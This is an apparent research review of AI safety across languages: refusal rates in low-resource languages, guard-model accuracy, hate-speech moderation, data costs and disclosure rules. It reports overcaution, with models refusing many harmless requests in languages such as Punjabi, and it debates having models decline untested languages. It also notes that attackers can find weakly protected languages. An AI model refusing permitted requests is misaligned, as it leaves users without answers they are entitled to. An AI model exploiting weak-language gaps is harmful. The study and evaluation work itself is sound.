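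Measuring at only one layer can also miss a signal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* took its main measurements at layer 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. The African study's main figures all come from a single layer, so they may miss such signals. The study detected no English signal in Qwen in Swahili, yet Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refused 23 percent of harmful Swahili requests and only 9 percent of harmless ones.

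Models also differ when the method is the same. The next table breaks down the harmful requests that models still did not refuse after the repair with 32 + 32 examples.

| Model | Classifier missed the harm (%) | Classifier caught the harm, but the model still didn't refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 | 67.8 |

Gemma almost always refused once the signal was strong enough, so a better classifier would fix most of its remaining failures. Qwen often failed to refuse even then. In Amharic, the classifier caught 84 percent of the harmful requests, but Qwen didn't refuse most of those. Qwen may be unable to write a refusal in Amharic, or it may have produced unusable text, which the study doesn't distinguish from harmful help.

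*When Safety Speaks a Language* suggests one reason for the difference. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, features related to safety overlapped in direction with features that mark the text's language. In Gemma, the two stayed largely separate. When the researchers altered safety features, the language of the answer sometimes changed too. A stronger safety signal may therefore carry over to other languages more cleanly in Gemma. However, the study covered eight languages with fairly plentiful text, and none of the six in which the repair was tested.

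## What would give speakers of every language equal protection?

Equal protection takes more than equal refusal rates. A model could refuse as many harmful requests in Punjabi as in English and still serve Punjabi speakers worse, because it also refuses their harmless requests or answers them in poor Punjabi. The right remedy depends on the cause. Guard models are the easiest to add, but they tend to be weak in the languages where they are most needed.

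### Three definitions and one threshold

Equal protection could mean that a model has the following in every language:

- the same harmful refusal rate, so that harmful help is equally hard to get
- the same false refusal rate, so that no group loses more harmless answers than another
- the same access to safe and useful answers, so that a harmless request is equally likely to get one

The third definition combines refusals with the quality of the answers:

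access = (1 − false refusal rate) × share of answers to harmless requests that are safe and useful

In this invented example, a model gives every request a harm score from 0 to 100 and refuses if the score reaches a threshold. The scores separate harmful from harmless requests better in English than in Hausa. The model's answers to harmless requests are safe and useful 80 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Hausa.

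| Language and threshold | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Access (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50 | 95 | 5 | 76 |
| Hausa, 50 | 70 | 15 | 51 |
| Hausa, 30 | 95 | 40 | 36 |
| Hausa, 70 | 45 | 5 | 57 |

A threshold of 50 for both languages meets none of the three definitions. At that threshold, the model refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones in Hausa than in the other language. Lowering the Hausa threshold to 30 equalises refusals of harmful requests, but the model then refuses 40 percent of harmless requests. Raising it to 70 equalises false refusals, but the model then answers more than half of the harmful requests. No threshold can equalise access, because access in Hausa would reach only 60 percent even if the model refused nothing, so equal access requires a model that is better at Hausa.

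A sensible standard also needs a minimum level, since a developer could achieve equality by making the model less safe in English.

If a model can't meet all three definitions of equal protection, the choice among them should depend on the subject. Help with building a weapon can hurt people anywhere, so refusing harmful requests matters most for that subject. For questions about pregnancy or medicines, a false refusal or a useless answer may do more damage.

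### Harmless requests that models refuse

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 27 sets of safety tests. Only five measured false refusals systematically, and seven did not consider them at all.

*IndicSafe* is a useful exception. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each of 12 South Asian languages. Of these prompts, 125 were harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Mistral 7B refused 61.6 percent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, 30.4 percent in Bengali and 24.0 percent in Odia. Llama 4 refused 23.2 percent in Telugu. Across all models and prompts, refusals and unclear answers were more common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi and Marathi, which the study considers better resourced.

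Not every model follows this pattern. Qwen1.5 7B refused harmless prompts most often in Hindi, at 33.6 percent, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini had the lowest rates. Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B are also small, old models, and the study gives no English refusal rates for comparison.

GPT-4o, the judge, also labelled 45.5 percent of Mistral 7B's answers unsafe. That label included factual errors, so the share of dangerous answers was probably lower.

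The study's most striking figure is less reliable. A model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time. But a judge that labels each answer correctly 85 percent of the time, with independent errors, would label all 12 versions correctly only 14 percent of the time (0.85^12), even if the model behaved identically in every language. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators (a kappa of 0.64) suggests that it was no more accurate than that.

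Newer commercial models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions in any language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 16 of its 3,600 questions, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused two, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none.

Filters outside the model can be much worse. Mustafa and Wu cite a test of filters that block any text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. These filters blocked 87.1 percent of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9 percent of harmless queries that mixed languages.

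What triggers a false refusal can also vary by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to remove the hate from hateful text. Swear words seemed to cause many of the false refusals in Spanish, whereas in French the models more often seemed to misread the meaning. Making a model less sensitive to swear words would therefore help Spanish speakers more than French speakers.

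### Systems that fail the same speakers twice

Content moderation, the process of deciding which posts to remove, involves the same two errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on hate speech in 11 languages. The harmless messages looked like hate, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words. Both sets were deliberately difficult, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary posts.

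The table covers three of the systems: a classifier trained to detect toxic language and two guard models.

| Language | Classifier: harmless flagged (%) | Classifier: hate missed (%) | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged (%) | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed (%) | PolyGuard: harmless flagged (%) | PolyGuard: hate missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8 | 42.1 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
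| French | 41.9 | 54.3 | 30.3 | 12.1 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 57.8 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 12.3 | 63.6 | 3.6 |
| Arabic | 43.9 | 51.7 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

The classifier flagged every message that scored above 0.5 in both languages, even though its typical score for a harmless message was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. As a result, it wrongly flagged more harmless messages in Portuguese and missed more hate in French. Setting a separate threshold for each language would only trade one kind of error for the other, because the classifier barely ranked hateful messages above harmless ones in either language.

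PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except romanised Hindi. The Arabic messages were clear enough for individual native speakers to sort them with a balanced accuracy of 86 percent (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless messages).

Romanised Hindi shows why a report has to include both false alarms and missed hate. Qwen3Guard missed 77 percent of the hateful messages in romanised Hindi, but it also flagged fewer harmless messages there than in any other language. A table of false alarms alone would therefore make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

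Using a larger model widened the differences between languages. The average AUC across nine languages rose from 0.65 with the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Both guard models were built to screen requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. All three researchers run or advise a company that develops moderation systems, and its approach matches their argument that a message should be judged by what it does rather than which words it contains.

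### Safe answers that are of little use

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on access. It uses matching harmful and harmless prompts about local situations in ten African languages and English. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for safety, cultural understanding and language quality.

| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language quality: African languages | Language quality: English |
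|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

In the two commercial models, speakers of these languages are now almost as well protected from harmful answers as English speakers, but they still get worse answers. The gap in language quality is about five to six times as large as the gap in safety. OpenAI made both the judge and the best model, so the judge may favour that model, but this would not obviously explain the difference between languages.

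The weaker models failed to help with many harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. A model can also be good at recognising harmful prompts and still give unsafe answers. Azime and colleagues asked AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. Its F1 score was 90.6, the highest of any open model, but its own answers scored only 55.1 for safety.

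### Which remedy fits which cause?

| Cause | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too little pretraining text | Collect more text and continue pretraining | The model may learn to help with harmful requests before it learns to refuse them |
| Safety training in too few languages | Add safety data, or train the model to process translations alike | Gains are smaller where the model barely knows the language |
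| Fragmentation | Add tokens for the language | Nobody has shown that this improves refusals |
| Romanised text missing from training | Train on both written forms | People spell romanised text in many ways |
| A harm signal too weak to trigger refusal | Recalibrate the threshold with a few examples | It can't help where harmful and harmless requests overlap |
| Any of these | Add a guard model | The guard model may have the same weakness |

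A developer should first find out whether the model understands harmless requests in the language. If it doesn't, recalibration and safety data will achieve little, but if it does, they can help and cost much less than new pretraining.

Models need a new safety test after any of these changes, because teaching a model a language can make it worse at things it already does well. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training on new languages weakened models' refusals even though the training data was harmless. Careful filtering may reduce the amount of data needed. In a Hindi study described in the same review, 40,000 carefully filtered training samples worked as well as or better than 200,000 unfiltered ones.

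### How well do guard models cover other languages?

A developer can add a guard model without retraining the main model, and one guard can protect several products. Claimed language coverage has grown quickly, from eight languages for Llama Guard, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), to 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard. The tests for a newer guard, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), include 133 languages, including Guaraní, Khmer and Tibetan.

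These numbers are weak evidence of quality. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a training set of 1.91 million samples, but Mustafa and Wu report that 77 percent of it is machine-translated from English. For languages other than English, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) relies on two collections of test prompts, one in 28 languages and the other in 17. Together they cover fewer than half of the 119 languages.

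*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on African material, based on questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 turned each question into a set of local rules for a chatbot. Other models wrote two conversations for each question, one that follows the rules and one that breaks them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages.

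The guard models had to find the conversations that broke the rules. The table gives their F1 scores, with a general-purpose model for comparison.

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
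| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

An F1 score of 60 is worse than it looks. If half of the conversations break the rules, a guard that flags every one of them finds all the violations and is right half the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

In African languages, PolyGuard scored below this and CultureGuard matched it. PolyGuard appears robust to the change of language only because its English score was already low.

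The comparison is somewhat unfair to PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and CultureGuard because they apply their own fixed categories of harm instead of the local rules. This could explain low scores in English, but not why Qwen3Guard and CultureGuard did so much worse in African languages. Faulty translation may explain part of that drop, since native speakers checked only 20 translations in each of four languages and a program filtered the rest.

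Azime and colleagues found a similar weakness with different prompts. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1 or less when sorting African-language prompts into safe and unsafe, where guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others flagged too many harmless ones. General-purpose models did better than the specialised guards.

A small guard model can work in these languages. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters, and it performed competitively with models up to 30 times its size. However, its training and test prompts came from the same model, Grok 3, so it may do less well on messages that people write.

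Another option is to translate a message into English and then check it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a 2025 study in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The accuracy of the check depends on the quality of the translation.

### Harms that English test data misses

Some harms are absent from English test data because they hardly arise in English-speaking countries. *IndicSafe* includes a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes. The judge labelled the result unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or unclear in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a study in Hausa in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b presented toxic local products as safe for people. A translated list of American household poisons would probably not have included these products.

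Translators can replace names without changing the idea of harm behind them. Mustafa and Wu criticise CultureGuard's training data for this, because its developers replaced American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but kept the Western categories of harm. By contrast, the Indonesian test set *IndoSafety* has seven categories of its own, including supernatural beliefs and regional separatism.

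Language also varies within a country and between countries that share it. Mustafa and Wu report that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian. About 9 percent of Qwen3Guard's training samples are in Mandarin, but *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard model for Taiwan, notes that these samples do not distinguish between regions. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that, in Twi, models tended to be less consistently cautious with prompts containing culturally familiar content than with standard test prompts.

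Local categories carry their own risk, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful. A model that treats separatism as a harm might refuse to explain the history of an independence movement. Governments and majority groups could use such categories to silence minorities. Developers can reduce this risk by pairing each category with harmless prompts on the same subject, written by people from the affected groups, and publishing how often the model refuses those prompts.

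### Who should build and pay for the data?

Professionals who adapted test prompts for one collection in 28 languages earned between 19 and 54 dollars an hour, according to Mustafa and Wu. It took more than 20 institutions to build a hate speech collection in 15 African languages. The Lacuna Fund, which supports datasets for underserved communities, paid for that collection. It also supported *AfriGuard*, together with Google.org.

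A basic test is much cheaper than a large training set. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per language give an 80 percent chance of detecting an error rate of 20 percent where other languages have 10. A test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts would therefore be a reasonable start. If each prompt took ten minutes to write at 54 dollars an hour, the prompts would cost

400 × (10 ÷ 60) × 54 = 3,600 dollars

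Checking the answers and producing separate results for each type of harm would add to the cost, but a large developer could still easily afford it for a hundred languages.

Finding people can be harder than paying them. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a volunteer project at Cohere, a company that develops multilingual models. The project's Burmese group began with 35 motivated volunteers but withdrew when civil war broke out. Other volunteers lost their connection during power cuts.

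It seems fair for the companies that profit from a model to pay for testing it, but they should not control every test. Sabadin and colleagues call for shared test sets that communities own and no single vendor controls. Peppin and colleagues want governments to fund long-term data collection and give researchers access to computing power.

### Should developers have to disclose what they have tested?

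Peppin and colleagues recommend that developers list the languages a model supports and report its performance in each. They point out that this is not standard practice, and that a short list does not stop people from using other languages. Mistral claims to support only a handful of languages, yet multilingual users rely heavily on its models.

A list of supported languages is less useful than a list of tested languages with separate results for each. Anthropic names the seven languages in which it tests harmful requests but combines the results, so a Hindi speaker can't tell how well the model handles such requests in Hindi.

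Publishing a model's error rates in each language, without the test prompts, would inform users and give attackers little new. Ordinary users have no practical way to measure these rates themselves. The main argument against disclosure is that it could show attackers which languages to try. Abdullahi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and publish overall trends instead of methods for getting past a guard. But an attacker with a translation program can quickly find a weak language without the published rates.

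Published tables also need enough test cases in each language for a fair comparison. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10 percent and each was tested on 100 cases, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 cases per language, the difference would shrink to 4.6 points.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation in each official EU language. This requirement doesn't cover Arabic or Turkish, which many EU residents speak. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require that risk assessments under this act and Britain's Online Safety Act report performance in the languages a service's users speak.

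International commitments on AI safety have focused less on language. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and 11 countries and regions joined the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that global safety initiatives neglected language diversity. Government bodies have since jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Farsi.

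### Should a model decline to work in untested languages?

A developer that has not tested a model in a language such as Igala can't vouch for the model's safety in that language. Until it has done so, it could have the model decline requests in Igala or reply to them in English. This would stop people from relying on protections that may not exist, and would give the developer a commercial reason to test more languages.

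One objection to refusing all requests in unsupported languages is that the burden would fall entirely on their speakers. If the model declined everything in Igala, people writing in Igala would get no useful answers. Peppin and colleagues warn that communities will fall behind as language models become part of more services. People who speak no English would lose the most, while an attacker could switch to a supported language.

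The restriction would also be hard to apply. Many people mix languages or write them in Latin letters, and a program that identifies languages may misidentify the language of these messages. Developers of open-weight models can't enforce the restriction at all.

Limiting only the riskiest functions would exclude fewer people. Commercial agents fetched harmful web pages far more often in Igbo than in English, so a developer could require confirmation before an agent acts on a request in an untested language and still let the model answer ordinary questions. For moderation, Sabadin and colleagues similarly propose that platforms send uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them. Both measures slow the service down, so they make more sense as temporary steps with a published date for testing than as permanent ones.
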